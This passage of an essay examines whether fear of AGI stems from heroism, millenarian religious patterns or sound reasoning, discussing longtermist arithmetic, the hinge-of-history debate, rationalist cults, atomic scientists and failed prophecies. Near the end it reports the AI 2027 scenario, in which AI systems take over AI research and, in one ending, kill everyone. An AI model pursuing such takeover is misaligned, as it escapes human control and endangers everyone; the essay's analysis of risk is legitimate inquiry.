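The idea is useful when everyone assumes that someone else is dealing with a problem. Anyone can adopt it, so it doesn't by itself flatter a chosen few. But ordinary responsibility ends at some point, such as when a nurse has reported a faulty machine to the right engineer and can go home. Under Harry's rule she would have to stay, and if the fault might kill everyone on Earth, she could never go home. Harry also makes serious mistakes in the novel, so his speech isn't simply Yudkowsky's advice to his readers.

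Some of those readers took it as an ideal anyway. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026), a hostile essay on the rationalists, calls the novel a "recruiting pipeline". In *Taking ethics seriously and enjoying the process*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, one contributor admits to often having this mindset but thinks its track record is "quite bad", partly because it leads people to take on more than they can manage.

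### The arithmetic of large stakes

A person can think the stakes are huge without any wish to be a hero, because the case for it rests largely on multiplication. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom supposed that a billion people would live on Earth at any one time for another billion years. If each lived for a century, there would be 10^16 future lives. He then considered a reduction of one millionth of one percentage point in the risk of losing them all:

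10^16 lives × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives, or 100 million

By Bostrom's estimate, someone who lowered the risk by an amount too small to detect would do as much good, on average, as someone who saved 100 million people. He called his assumptions conservative because they leave out space settlement and digital minds.

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) argues that the multiplication is correct but misleading. Bostrom's small number is a cut in the total risk over a billion years. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to stay below about two in a million in every century. Many longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future are among the most important things about our actions, put the risk in this century alone at 15% to 20%, roughly 100,000 times that limit. People alive today can also do little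 about the risk in the year 500,000.

A post on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre uses a model in which survivors of this century face the same level of danger in later ones. If that level is 20% a century, removing all of this century's risk is worth at most five times the value of a single century. The more dangerous you think every century is, the less you gain by getting through this one. To keep Bostrom's astronomical figure, you have to believe that we live at a special moment, when the danger is high but will soon fall to almost nothing and stay there.

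The case for worrying about AGI can do without future people altogether. About 8 billion people are alive today. A project that cut the risk of their all being killed by 0.1 percentage points would save 8 million lives on average:

8,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 8,000,000

Thorstad mentions an estimate that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. At that price, saving 8 million people would cost $40 billion, so a 0.1-percentage-point cut in the risk would be a bargain at anything less. Thorstad also lists many objections that philosophers have raised to the argument from future lives. Several of them barely affect this calculation, which leaves out future lives.

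| Objection | Future lives (10^16) | Living people (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| It is no loss if happy people never come to exist | Applies | Does not apply |
| The welfare of future people should count for less | Applies | Does not apply |
| Later catastrophes would destroy most of what we save | Applies | Hardly applies, since most people now living will have died by then |
| Nobody should stake much on a minute probability | Applies | Much weaker at 1 in 1,000 |
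| Duties to people we have wronged come first | Applies | Applies |
| Nobody knows whether a project lowers the risk by this much | Applies | Applies |

The last of these is the most serious problem for the smaller sum. The 0.1 points is only an illustration, and nobody has measured how much any safety project lowers the risk. Some projects may raise it, since people who feared AGI helped found and fund the companies now racing to build it.

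Neither calculation gives any one person the decisive role that Harry Potter has. If 10,000 people together produced the 0.1-point cut, each would save 800 lives on average. That would be an excellent career, and a donor could match it by spending $4 million on bed nets.

### Whether we live at the most influential time

A sceptic may feel that it would be too much of a coincidence to be alive at the one moment that decides everything. The most careful version of this argument came from inside effective altruism. One of the movement's founders, the philosopher William MacAskill, set it out in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020). He measures how influential a time is by how much good a person could expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly at that time, rather than investing them for later. The claim he tests is that we are among the very most influential people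 ever, out of an astronomical number. His main argument against it goes like this:

1. If humanity survives the next few centuries, an astronomical number of people will probably live after us.
2. Before looking at particular evidence, you should treat yourself as a random pick from everyone who ever lives.
3. So the starting probability that you are among the million most influential people is minute.
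4. The evidence that we are so influential is too weak to overcome this, and faulty reasoning would explain why we seem to be.
5. So we are probably not among them.

If people settled just 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way, a trillion trillion people could live in the future. The starting probability would then be one in a million trillion, about the same as the chance of being dealt three royal flushes in a row. If only a hundred trillion people were still to come, it would be one in 100 million.

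A claim can be believable even if it was very improbable at the start. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely unlikely, yet you don't doubt it when you see it. But if the cards come out in perfect order, you suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill thinks the claim that we live at the hinge of history is "fishy" in the same way, because bad reasoning is a likelier explanation for why we believe it. Events around us are more vivid than those of the distant past and future, and people who want more action against extinction have a motive to overstate the danger. He quotes Li Si, a statesman of ancient China, who urged his ruler to conquer the neighbouring states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

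MacAskill then asks how strong the evidence would have to be to raise a probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10. It would have to be about 10 million times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false. For a barely statistically significant result from a well-run medical trial, that ratio is about three. In 2020 the case for AI as the hinge consisted of informal arguments that few outside critics had examined closely, and he saw no reason to give them millions of times the weight of a good trial.

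He did accept that our time is unusual. Everyone lives on one planet, and the economy is growing at a rate that can't last. If it grew by 2% a year for another 10,000 years, there would be 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. But these facts only suggest that the most influential people may live within the next few thousand years, and he had a second argument that they will come after us. People in 1600 believed in witches who summoned storms, and knew nothing of most existential risks. Since knowledge has made each age better at doing good, later people should be more influential than we are, and altruists should generally save their resources for them.

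Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects to the first step. MacAskill's version of the claim assumes that humanity will survive and spread through space, but Parfit called our time the hinge because we might not survive it. If we knew that MacAskill's version was true, preventing extinction would not be urgent. Allowing for early extinction greatly raises the starting probability. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation, of 7.7 billion people, is the last. If it is, a million people are 1 in 7,700 of everyone from now on, and multiplying by the 10% chance gives a starting probability of 1 in 77,000. This is more than ten trillion times the figure of one in a million trillion.

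The 10% figure is a claim about how dangerous our time is, so a sceptic needn't grant it. But even at 1 in 10,000, the result would be about 1 in 77 million, still far above MacAskill's lowest figure. Mogensen also objects that the second argument implies we are more influential than everyone before us, which by the same reasoning should be unlikely if we are a random pick from history.

Karnofsky doubts that anyone should treat our century as a random pick. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, he supposes that humanity will launch a galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 100,000 years. Each of those thousand centuries then has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of mattering most to the launch. He put the chance for this century at 15% to 30%, and he accepts that specific evidence about AI still has to justify the difference of a hundredfold or more.

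He also admits that he has suspected himself of "delusions of grandeur". He answers in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* that the alternatives are strange too. Someone who expects people to settle the galaxy 100,000 years from now, rather than soon, still places us in a tiny fraction of its history, right at the start. Being sure that it will never happen requires great confidence about the limits of technology or about how humanity will end.

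Karnofsky's other objection is that some people will presumably live in the most important century, and a habit of dismissing such claims would mislead them. Dismissing the claim in every century would be wrong only once, but that one mistake could do more harm than all the correct dismissals did good. This is a reason to examine the evidence, though people in Li Si's position could have used the same defence.

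MacAskill has since changed his mind. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he took human-level AI within three to five years quite seriously. He had been comparing predictions based on the inside view and the outside view, and thought the inside view had done better on the coronavirus, solar power and AI. He also thought the evidence about AI was far better than before, and that investment in it was making a one-time jump from a tiny share of the economy to a large one. He regretted that his comparison was informal, and warned that superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, did not share many of his views. But his history fits badly with the idea that people believe they live at a special moment because it flatters them. He could have believed this about his own generation all along, but he argued against it until AI improved.

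Even if this is the decisive century, most people alive in it will have no part in deciding the outcome. MacAskill gives the example of a farmer in the Central African Republic, who has no access to whatever opportunities there may be to safeguard the future. It takes a further argument to get from living at an important time to being an important person, and wishful thinking could more easily enter at that step.

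### The hidden pleasure of apocalypse

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that AI able to match a leading laboratory's researchers would arrive in 2027. The next day, the blogger Alex Wennerberg published *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* He does not judge whether the forecasts are true, and he assumes that the forecasters are sincere, but their calm puzzles him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, had put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, in a tone that Wennerberg thinks would suit a fun fact about the staff. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris had written, in a long and carefully qualified post, of a roughly 20% chance that within a year people would be dead, enslaved or unable to live normally.

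Wennerberg thinks that such people have trained themselves out of panic, and that they also deny feeling a perverse pleasure. It is a little exciting to imagine yourself as John Connor, the hero who fights the machines in the *Terminator* films, and there would be glory in that battle even if you lost. His evidence is the futures the forecasters describe. In the plan they prefer, people delay superintelligence until 2040, then wait for it with champagne at an "End Of The World Party". They give a few short paragraphs to the plan of simply not building it, which they consider unrealistic and, he suspects, boring.

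The pleasure is older than computers. *An Anthology of Global Risk* quotes H. G. Wells joking in 1897 that a writer who warned of human extinction might not get the recognition he deserved even when it happened. But Wennerberg's evidence that this pleasure motivates today's researchers is weak. A scenario in which everything changes takes more pages to describe than one in which life goes on as usual, whoever writes it. Surgeons and air-crash investigators also discuss death calmly, and few people take this as a sign that they enjoy it. Wennerberg also says the researchers must deny the pleasure, so their denials can't count as evidence against his claim.

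The idea could still be tested, although Wennerberg offers no evidence from such tests. If pleasure drives the belief, worried researchers should score higher on measures of thrill-seeking, or of the need to feel important, than colleagues who know as much about AI but worry less. The worried researchers should also be slow to accept good news, feel some disappointment when a danger turns out to be smaller than they feared, and prefer remedies that give them a role. Private letters and diaries would be better evidence than public posts, which people write with an audience in mind.

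Some public evidence counts against him. Duncan describes a gathering of nearly 500 people in Berkeley in December 2025 where the organiser's voice broke as he said he didn't think they would make it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 458* (2026) that he was struggling to get his mind right for the changes ahead, and that slowing AI down would probably be good if everyone could do it together. Neither man sounds as if he has got rid of his fear. If MIRI's campaign for a halt succeeded, it would bring about the dull future that the forecasters gave a few paragraphs, and leave MIRI's own staff with no machine to defeat. Appealing to the public is also odd if the attraction was being one of the few people who save the world.

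### What the role does to people

Better evidence that the role attracts people comes from groups where it did harm. For *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), Ozy Brennan, a member of the rationalist community, interviewed ten people who had been involved with groups on its edges. Brennan thinks Yudkowsky's essays implicitly promised that people who learned to think better could join a small elite that shapes the future of humanity. The promise appealed especially to people with serious troubles, such as mental illness, unemployment or rejection by their families. Many of them wanted an authority to perfect them and then give them a part in the plan to save the world.

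Feeling responsible for the future turned out fairly well for Mike Blume. He was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined Benton House, an early group home for rationalists. On tired mornings he would tell himself that the "lightcone", jargon for the whole future of the observable universe, depended on his getting out of bed and learning to program. He says you burn out on this eventually, but he did learn to program. He now works as a programmer and donates to AI safety and global health charities.

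Brennan describes people who expect AGI to kill everyone unless someone makes a heroic effort to stop it, but who lack the skills or the health to help. Some drift between small grants and badly run charities. Others spend many hours in tense conversations about their own psychology, because they think their procrastination or trauma is keeping them from averting extinction. People in that position will put up with a lot from someone who offers to fix these problems.

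At Leverage Research, an organisation that tried to build a complete theory of the mind, colleagues lived together, dated one another and put each other through hours-long "debugging" sessions. Several of its research groups came to believe in demons. The leader of Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, convinced some followers that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed. They concluded that almost any sacrifice to cure him was worth it, using the same reasoning that justifies large sacrifices when the stakes are high, but with a made-up estimate of what one man would achieve.

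The worst case is the Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchist transhumanists linked to six violent deaths. Ian Leslie, in his newsletter *The Ruffian*, recounts a gun battle in Vermont in which a Border Patrol agent and a member of the group died, and the shooting of another member's parents in Pennsylvania. Brennan attributes the violence mainly to an obscure version of decision theory, the study of rational choice, which says you should always escalate when threatened. One interviewee who knew the group also pointed to the role itself: "It's a story in which they matter". He said that if every act has cosmic meaning, small things seem as important as big ones, so a gunfight with the police feels like an argument about the dishes.

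Belief in the danger can't cause this on its own, since the residents of Benton House shared it and mostly learned to drive, wrote blog posts and found jobs. Brennan found that groups did better when they had outside tasks at which they could visibly fail, and worse when they spent their days discussing their feelings and saw few outsiders. Members of both Leverage and the Zizians felt they were among the most important people who had ever lived, and had no outside task to interrupt that feeling. Actual work on AI safety involves a lot of paperwork and small code changes, which Brennan says most rationalists get used to.

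The essay draws on ten interviews about groups that Brennan chose largely because they went wrong, so it can't show how common such harm is. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, just dysfunctional in more interesting ways. The essay does show that the promise of helping to save humanity drew some vulnerable people into these groups and kept them there. It provides much less evidence about university researchers who work on AI safety during the day and go home to their families.

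### The atomic scientists

The physicists who built the atomic bomb fit every part of the role. After August 1945 they believed that civilisation was at stake and that they had only a few years before other countries got the bomb. Because of wartime secrecy, few outsiders understood the bomb, and the physicists had made it themselves. Some had wanted such a role for years. Leo Szilard, who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had read a novel by H. G. Wells about atomic war the year before. He had also told a friend that if he wanted to help save mankind, he would go into nuclear physics.

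The danger was nevertheless real. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to catch up. Many of the scientists said about five, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The scientists plainly felt like the most important people alive, but a critic who dismissed their warnings for that reason in 1945 would have been wrong about the danger.

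Physicists who warned about nuclear weapons could point to photographs of Hiroshima, while in 2005 Yudkowsky and Bostrom, who were among the first to worry about AGI, had only an argument about a machine that nobody knew how to build. The physicists also took their case to outsiders almost at once. They founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, lobbied Congress and helped win civilian control of atomic energy in 1946. Lawmakers and generals could argue with them, but outsiders couldn't argue with Leverage's secret research groups.

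Their warning was more reliable than their view of what had to happen next. Many of them thought the only alternative to nuclear war was some form of world government, but eighty years have passed without either.

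## Comparisons with religious movements that expect the end of the world

Religious movements have presented the future as a choice between ruin and a remade world for over two thousand years, and the atomic scientists saw much the same choice. Some critics think concern about AGI risk is the latest version of this belief. They argue that people who grow up with stories about the end of the world find them natural, and so accept a technical version on weak evidence. This explanation differs from the one based on heroism, because someone can expect the end of the world without hoping to help prevent it. Cegłowski compared AI worries to religion in his 2016 talk, but scholars of religion had begun working on the comparison about ten years earlier and have more precise terms for it.

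### What scholars mean by millenarianism

Apocalypticism is the belief that the present world will soon end and give way to a transformed one. The word comes from the Greek for "revelation" and didn't originally suggest bad news. Jewish and Christian apocalypses encouraged suffering people by promising them something better. In the Associated Press' *AI Apocalypse?* (2025), Domenico Agostini, who studies ancient apocalyptic literature, says we have completely changed the word's meaning.

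Millenarianism is a movement's expectation of imminent, total, collective salvation on earth. The name comes from the Latin for a thousand, after the thousand-year reign of Christ in the Book of Revelation. The historian Norman Cohn, who studied revolutionary Christian movements of the Middle Ages, gave the best-known definition. *New Religious Movements*, an encyclopedia article, quotes the five marks of the salvation that millenarians expect:

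- It is collective, because the faithful enjoy it as a group.
- It is earthly, and so does not take place in some other-worldly heaven.
- It is imminent, and will come both soon and suddenly.
- It is total, because it makes life perfect rather than merely better.
- It is miraculous, because supernatural agents bring it about or help to.

Later research on new religions showed that this definition was too narrow. The members of Heaven's Gate, who killed themselves together near San Diego in 1997, hoped to board a spaceship and had never expected salvation on earth. Other groups put their faith in extraterrestrials who obey natural laws, so "superhuman" describes their rescuers better than "supernatural".

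Catherine Wessinger, a scholar of millenarian movements, divides their beliefs into two main kinds. In the catastrophic kind, believers think the world is so corrupt that a cataclysm must sweep it away before salvation can come. In the progressive kind, they think people will build the better world themselves, usually by following a divine plan. Writing for PBS, she says the catastrophic kind makes sense to people who have suffered hardship and persecution, and the progressive kind to people who are more optimistic about human nature. CenSAMM's *Millenarianism* (2021), a dictionary entry from a British research centre on these movements, lists another type in her scheme, "avertive" apocalypticism, in which people can still prevent the catastrophe by responding in the right way.

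In *Apocalyptic AI*, Robert Geraci (2008), a scholar of religion and technology, names three main features of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: believers feel alienated from the world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to receive purified bodies to live in it.

Svenungsson points out in *Millenarianism* that scholars use the word in such varied ways that any exact definition is partly a matter of choice. Crockford (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, uses it loosely for beliefs that technology will bring either a golden age or the destruction of humanity. Under that definition, anyone who thinks AI could cause extinction is a millenarian, so calling them one tells us nothing new about them. Cohn's and Geraci's lists are more useful because a belief that AI could cause extinction can fail to match them.

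### Moravec and Kurzweil

Geraci developed his account to explain two writers who looked forward to superintelligent machines, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Both argued that computing power would grow exponentially until machines far surpassed people, and that people would then copy their minds into machines (uploading). Kurzweil uses "the singularity" to mean the point after which machines would improve themselves so fast that nobody today can foresee the results.

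Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, finds all three of his features, alienation, a new world and new bodies, in the books of Moravec and Kurzweil. The alienation comes from having a body. People learn slowly, forget quickly and have only a few decades to think, and Moravec considered the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst thing about dying. The new world is one of pure computation, which spreads through space until, in Kurzweil's view, the universe wakes up. The new bodies are robotic at first and later virtual. Both men also expect a resurrection, since a powerful enough computer could simulate the dead so exactly that, on their view of personal identity, the copy would be as good as the original. They think evolution, rather than God, guarantees all of this.

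Cohn's marks fit them nearly as well. The change they expect is total, and Kurzweil has put it in 2045. It begins on Earth and then spreads beyond it, with superhuman machines in place of Cohn's miracles. Salvation is collective, but some people may miss it. Moravec warned that machines might one day consume humans who stayed on Earth too long, which is why Hughes (2008), in *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, compares Moravec's future to the Christian belief that God will carry off the faithful and leave the rest behind.

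Kurzweil does little to resist the comparison. *The Singularity Is Near* includes a joke photograph of him holding a sign with the book's title, like a street preacher. When the Associated Press asked him in 2025 whether AI was his religion, he eventually said yes.

Geraci also makes a stronger claim, that these beliefs result from the Jewish and Christian apocalyptic ideas that pervade Western culture. Resemblance alone can't show this, because people who want to avoid death and have computers might think of uploading without any religious influence. His best evidence is a contrast with Japan, where Shinto priests performed rituals when factories installed their first industrial robots, and where the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. If popular ideas about robots differ where the religious background differs, religion may have helped to shape them. But this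 compares only two countries, and Japan and the United States differ in many other ways too.

LessWrong's 2016 survey provides a little evidence about the rationalists. About 84% of those who answered a question on religion held no religious views, but only about 30% came from families without any. Most had therefore left a religion they grew up with, or had at least grown up near one. These figures fit Geraci's view that people who have put ordinary religion aside may look to technology for transcendence and meaning. However, one would expect similar figures among young programmers in general, most of whom have not organised their lives around AI.

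### People who want AGI stopped

Moravec and Kurzweil are optimists, so a critic who uses the comparison to explain fear of AGI must show that it also fits people who are afraid. The clearest example of such people is the campaign to stop AGI development, which includes Yudkowsky and his institute, MIRI. The table checks the optimists and the campaign for the scholars' features and for the belief in a fixed outcome that Geraci finds in ancient apocalypses.

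| Feature | Moravec and Kurzweil | People who want AGI stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Collective | Yes, though some people may miss out | Everyone dies together, including those who gave the warning |
| Earthly | At first, then throughout the universe | Yes |
| Imminent | Within decades | Within years or decades |
| Total | Everything becomes better | Everyone dies, or life goes on much as before |
| Miraculous | Superhuman machines save people | Superhuman machines kill people, and governments have to save them |
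| Alienation from the world | Strong | Weak, since they want to keep the world they have |
| A new world | Yes | Not promised |
| Transformed bodies | Yes | Not promised |
| Fixed outcome | Yes, evolution guarantees it | No, a ban could prevent the disaster |

Like these religious movements, the campaigners expect something vast to happen soon. They differ most in offering no salvation. Heaven's Gate promised its converts a place on a spaceship, but converts to MIRI's view gain nothing that unbelievers don't also get. If the campaign fails, they die with everyone else, and if it succeeds, they go on living in the same imperfect world. Hughes observes that even the bleakest religious visions usually promise something afterwards. In the Norse Ragnarok, gods and humans fall and the earth perishes, but a new earth rises and a few survivors live on it in peace. He dates the popularity of endings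 without redemption to the nuclear age, when people had a physical reason to imagine one.

Some campaigners do still hope for paradise. Yudkowsky still thinks a superintelligence with the right goals could do immense good if people learned how to build one. Someone who expects either extinction or paradise is much closer to Cohn's millenarians than someone like Hinton, who told the Associated Press he wanted the public to understand the risks and put pressure on politicians.

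Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, gets a better match by combining AI optimists and pessimists. Thelot's pattern has six stages: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to human survival, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, the complaint about imperfect bodies, the prophecy of liberation and the final utopia come from optimists such as Kurzweil, while the threat to survival comes from pessimists such as Yudkowsky. Some people believe the whole sequence, but many of those who signed the 2023 extinction statement would recognise only the middle stages. The pattern also fits ordinary dangers. Thelot illustrates the rescue with scientists who work out at the last second how to divert an asteroid, which is what people would have to do if a real asteroid were coming.

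Wessinger's avertive type is a closer match, because MIRI thinks people can prevent the disaster. *New Religious Movements* gives the example of Elizabeth Clare Prophet, the leader of the Church Universal and Triumphant, who taught in the late 1980s that people could avert nuclear war by reciting "decrees" that called on ascended masters for protection. MIRI instead wants governments to restrict the development of a technology, a remedy that unbelievers can understand and criticise. People can follow the argument for it without accepting a revelation, and many outsiders attack its individual steps. Without the prayers and the revelation, "avertive apocalypticism" is just the belief that a catastrophe is coming unless people act. Mascareño (2024), in *Contemporary visions of the next apocalypse*, finds the same script, of a disaster that is inevitable yet avoidable, in responses to climate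 change, so the script can't be a sign that a danger is imaginary.

Research on new religions also suggests that groups expect catastrophe more when society opposes them and grow more optimistic as they become comfortable in it. The Holy Order of MANS, which began among Californian hippies in the 1960s with hopes of a New Age, came to expect more of a catastrophe after it met opposition. The people who fear AGI have moved in nearly the opposite way. Yudkowsky's institute turned from hope to fear in 2005, when few outsiders noticed it enough to persecute it. Calling for a halt to AGI development became its main work in 2024, after senators and prize-winning scientists had begun to take the danger seriously, whereas a typical millenarian sect would be expected to grow calmer as it gained acceptance.

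### Hope, despair and Hughes's four errors

Beth Singler, an anthropologist of AI, has studied why the same prospect fills some people with hope and others with dread. She observed hope at a two-day transhumanist conference at a British university, where about sixty people, mostly young men, heard speakers describe a future without suffering or death. She found despair in her reading of the forum LessWrong. According to Geraci and Robinson's (2019) *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, she argues that anxiety lies at the root of both. The transhumanists were anxious about suffering and decaying bodies, and the forum's users about the machines that might follow.

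Her main example from LessWrong is "Roko's Basilisk", a thought experiment that a user posted in 2010, in which a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it was possible but had not helped to create it. Some readers were badly frightened, and Yudkowsky banned the topic. Several users noticed its likeness to the angry God of Sunday school. The likeness is poor evidence about why people fear AGI, though, because the usual argument is that an AI might kill everyone while pursuing some other goal, regardless of who had helped it.

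During the conference, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go. One speaker was pleased because he had won a bet on the timing, while someone who had watched a game wrote online that they were now scared. If anxiety underlies both reactions, it may explain why neither person was indifferent, but it can't explain why one was pleased and the other scared.

Hughes, a sociologist sympathetic to transhumanism, was more interested in how such feelings distort judgement. His chapter appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, directly before one by Yudkowsky on cognitive biases. The people who worried about AGI were therefore publishing the comparison with millenarians themselves. Hughes describes four errors: the manic error is excessive optimism, the depressive error is excessive pessimism, the fatalist error is believing that nothing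 anyone does can change the outcome, and the messianic error is believing that one person, group or project has a unique role in bringing about salvation.

All four errors are easy to find in arguments about AI, including those made by people who don't fear it. Kurzweil has insisted that progress in computing continued through wars and depressions, which leaves little for anyone to decide. Max Tegmark, the physicist who helped to organise the 2023 pause letter, described the heads of the four big American AI companies to the Associated Press as "modern-day prophets". He said each of them claims that AI is so dangerous that he has to build it himself and nobody else should. If that account is fair, it is a very clear example of the messianic error.

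Hughes adds that a realistic assessment may justify great pessimism. Fear of the apocalypse was reasonable during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and sometimes one person does change history. You therefore can't diagnose someone's pessimism as excessive without first examining the evidence about AI and estimating the danger yourself.

Hughes does suggest one test that requires no such estimate. Because all four errors lead people to underrate politics and collective action, he asks whether a group is trying to win public support for a policy. By this test, MIRI's public campaign for a halt looks healthier than a plan for a few brilliant people to build a safe superintelligence before anyone else, which was closer to the institute's original idea. Hughes also warns that millenarians tend to divide the world into friends and enemies and may come to accept authoritarian rule or violence when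 the stakes seem high enough. A campaign that seeks public support can still develop these tendencies.

Hughes's example of apocalyptic fear doing good is the millennium bug. Old software stored years as two digits, and in the late 1990s people feared that on 1 January 2000 computers would read the year as 1900 and fail. Some bought generators, guns and food. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs and new equipment, and hardly anything went wrong. Hughes reports that many analysts credit the repairs, although people still dispute how much of the spending was necessary. Crockford mentions the episode only as a feared technological apocalypse in which very few problems occurred. Whether it counts as a failed prophecy depends on whether the repairs prevented the failures.

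### The argument from failed prophecies

Even someone who accepts that AGI risk differs from religion may be skeptical because people have predicted the end of the world many times and been wrong. In a 2018 essay for CenSAMM, Geraci asked Moravec and Kurzweil why anyone should believe the latest apocalyptic vision when none has yet come true. Thelot cites a list of more than 200 predicted dates for the end and concludes that warnings about AI matter less for policy than as an expression of ancient anxieties.

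The argument becomes clearer with numbers. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating the chance that something will happen next time from how often it has happened before:

chance next time = (successes + 1) ÷ (attempts + 2)

The extra 1 and 2 represent ignorance at the start, when any rate of success seems as likely as any other. If 100 prophecies have all failed, the chance that the next will come true is

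(0 + 1) ÷ (100 + 2) = 1/102, or about 1%

With 200 failures, the rule gives a probability of about 0.5%. This is far below Hubinger's figure of over 10% for extinction within a decade, but it doesn't justify ignoring the warning. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people means 80 million deaths on average. The rule's estimate is also only a starting point, which should be raised or lowered using Bayes' theorem and evidence about AI.

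One objection is that nobody would be alive to count a fulfilled prophecy of extinction. If people on each of 1,000 planets hear 100 predictions of their extinction, and each prediction has a 1% chance of coming true, about 366 planets will survive. If the chance is 5%, only about 6 will. In both cases, historians on every surviving planet will find that all 100 predictions failed, however dangerous their world is. Far fewer planets survive when the danger is high, but philosophers disagree about whether people can treat their own survival as evidence that the danger was low.

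This objection is weaker than it may seem. Most religious prophecies predicted a return of Christ, a flood or a day of judgement, not the death of everyone, so plenty of people would have been around to notice if they had come true. Their failure is therefore good evidence that reading scripture or having visions is a poor way to learn the future.

Whether they are also evidence about AI depends on which predictions one counts as similar, and the rule provides no way to choose them. Someone could count only specialists' warnings about dangers in their own fields. There is no agreed list of these, but if 20 out of 100 had come true, the rule would give 21/102, or about 21%. The atomic scientists' forecast of a Soviet bomb would be among the successes, and warnings about the millennium bug could be counted as either a success or a failure. Someone else could count predictions of great advances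 in AI, which for decades proved too early. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to the British government that most researchers in the field were disappointed with what they had achieved in 25 years. A third person could say that nothing resembles the creation of a superintelligence, so there are no earlier cases. The rule would then give 1/2, which should not be treated as a forecast.

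Geraci thought Kurzweil's appeal to measurable trends in technology was more promising, at least on the face of it, than a visionary's claim that a dream had revealed the world's doom. He still considered it an enormous leap from the AI of 2018 to godlike machines, citing a Google program that suggested short replies to emails. That example is now badly outdated, since successors to such programs write most of the code at some AI companies. His doubts about uploading, or copying a human mind into a machine, have held up much better. Nobody is close to doing this, so the part of Moravec's and Kurzweil's vision that most resembles religion also has the least evidence behind it.

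### What believers do when a date passes

Singler and Watts (2024), in *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that AI can be seen as a millenarian project because its ultimate goal, a machine equal to human intelligence, always seems to lie in the future. It does, but partly because people keep raising the standard. Playing chess well seemed to require general intelligence until a computer did it, whereas the wait for the second coming has involved no such partial progress.

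Groups that set an exact date for the end of the world have to respond when it passes. The followers of William Miller, an American preacher, expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. Most drifted away when he did not appear, but some decided that the date was correct and that the event had taken place in heaven. The Seventh-day Adventist Church grew out of this second group. Other groups avoid exact dates. The scholar Jacqueline Stone describes a "managed millennialism" in which salvation will come soon enough for members' efforts to matter, but not so soon that it disrupts their daily lives.

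The most famous study of a failed prediction is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologist Leon Festinger and his colleagues Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, an American who believed that she received messages from other worlds, predicted a great flood and promised her followers that flying saucers would rescue them. Festinger's team secretly joined the group. As Lyman explains in *The Spectator*, they wanted to test the idea that people with strong convictions will try harder to convert others when given undeniable proof that they are wrong. They reported that Martin's followers did this when neither the flood nor the saucers came. The book helped establish the theory of cognitive dissonance, which concerns the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs.

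Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, argues that nearly the reverse was true. According to Kelly, Martin recanted, and her group stopped seeking converts and dissolved. Kelly also accuses the researchers of serious misconduct. *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, reproduces the charges, which include fake psychic messages and interference in a child welfare investigation. Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had "precipitated" the climax of the events he was supposed to be observing. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* reports that Kelly drew on periodicals of the time, an author's original notes and the later lives of the group's members. A passage from that report, included in *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?* (2025), shows that not everyone accepts that this overturns the whole study. But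 if the researchers helped cause the behaviour they described, the case can't show how believers act when left alone.

Critics who expect AGI worriers to double down when their forecasts fail can therefore no longer rely on Festinger's book, their best-known evidence, though the Adventists show that a belief can survive the failure of its predicted date. The LessWrong post points out that Yudkowsky also relied on the book, in an essay about how groups grow more extreme when their moderate members leave, and calls for the essay to be reconsidered. A reviewer of Cohn in The New York Review of Books remarks that people who believe in apocalyptic promises rarely study earlier movements, and so aren't troubled by those movements' "melancholy record" of failure. The LessWrong community, at least, had studied that record and was checking its sources.

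The AI Futures Project provides a better test, because it publishes dates. In April 2025 it released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and, in one of its two endings, kill everyone. Around the end of that year, well before the forecast could be proved wrong, the group decided that progress would be slower and moved its estimate for AI that could write software entirely on its own from 2027 to the early 2030s. In November 2026 it moved its forecasts earlier. Everyone who wrote that update now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Until then, even the one who expected it soonest had given it only even odds of arriving before 2029. Their main reason for the change was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one laboratory's research.

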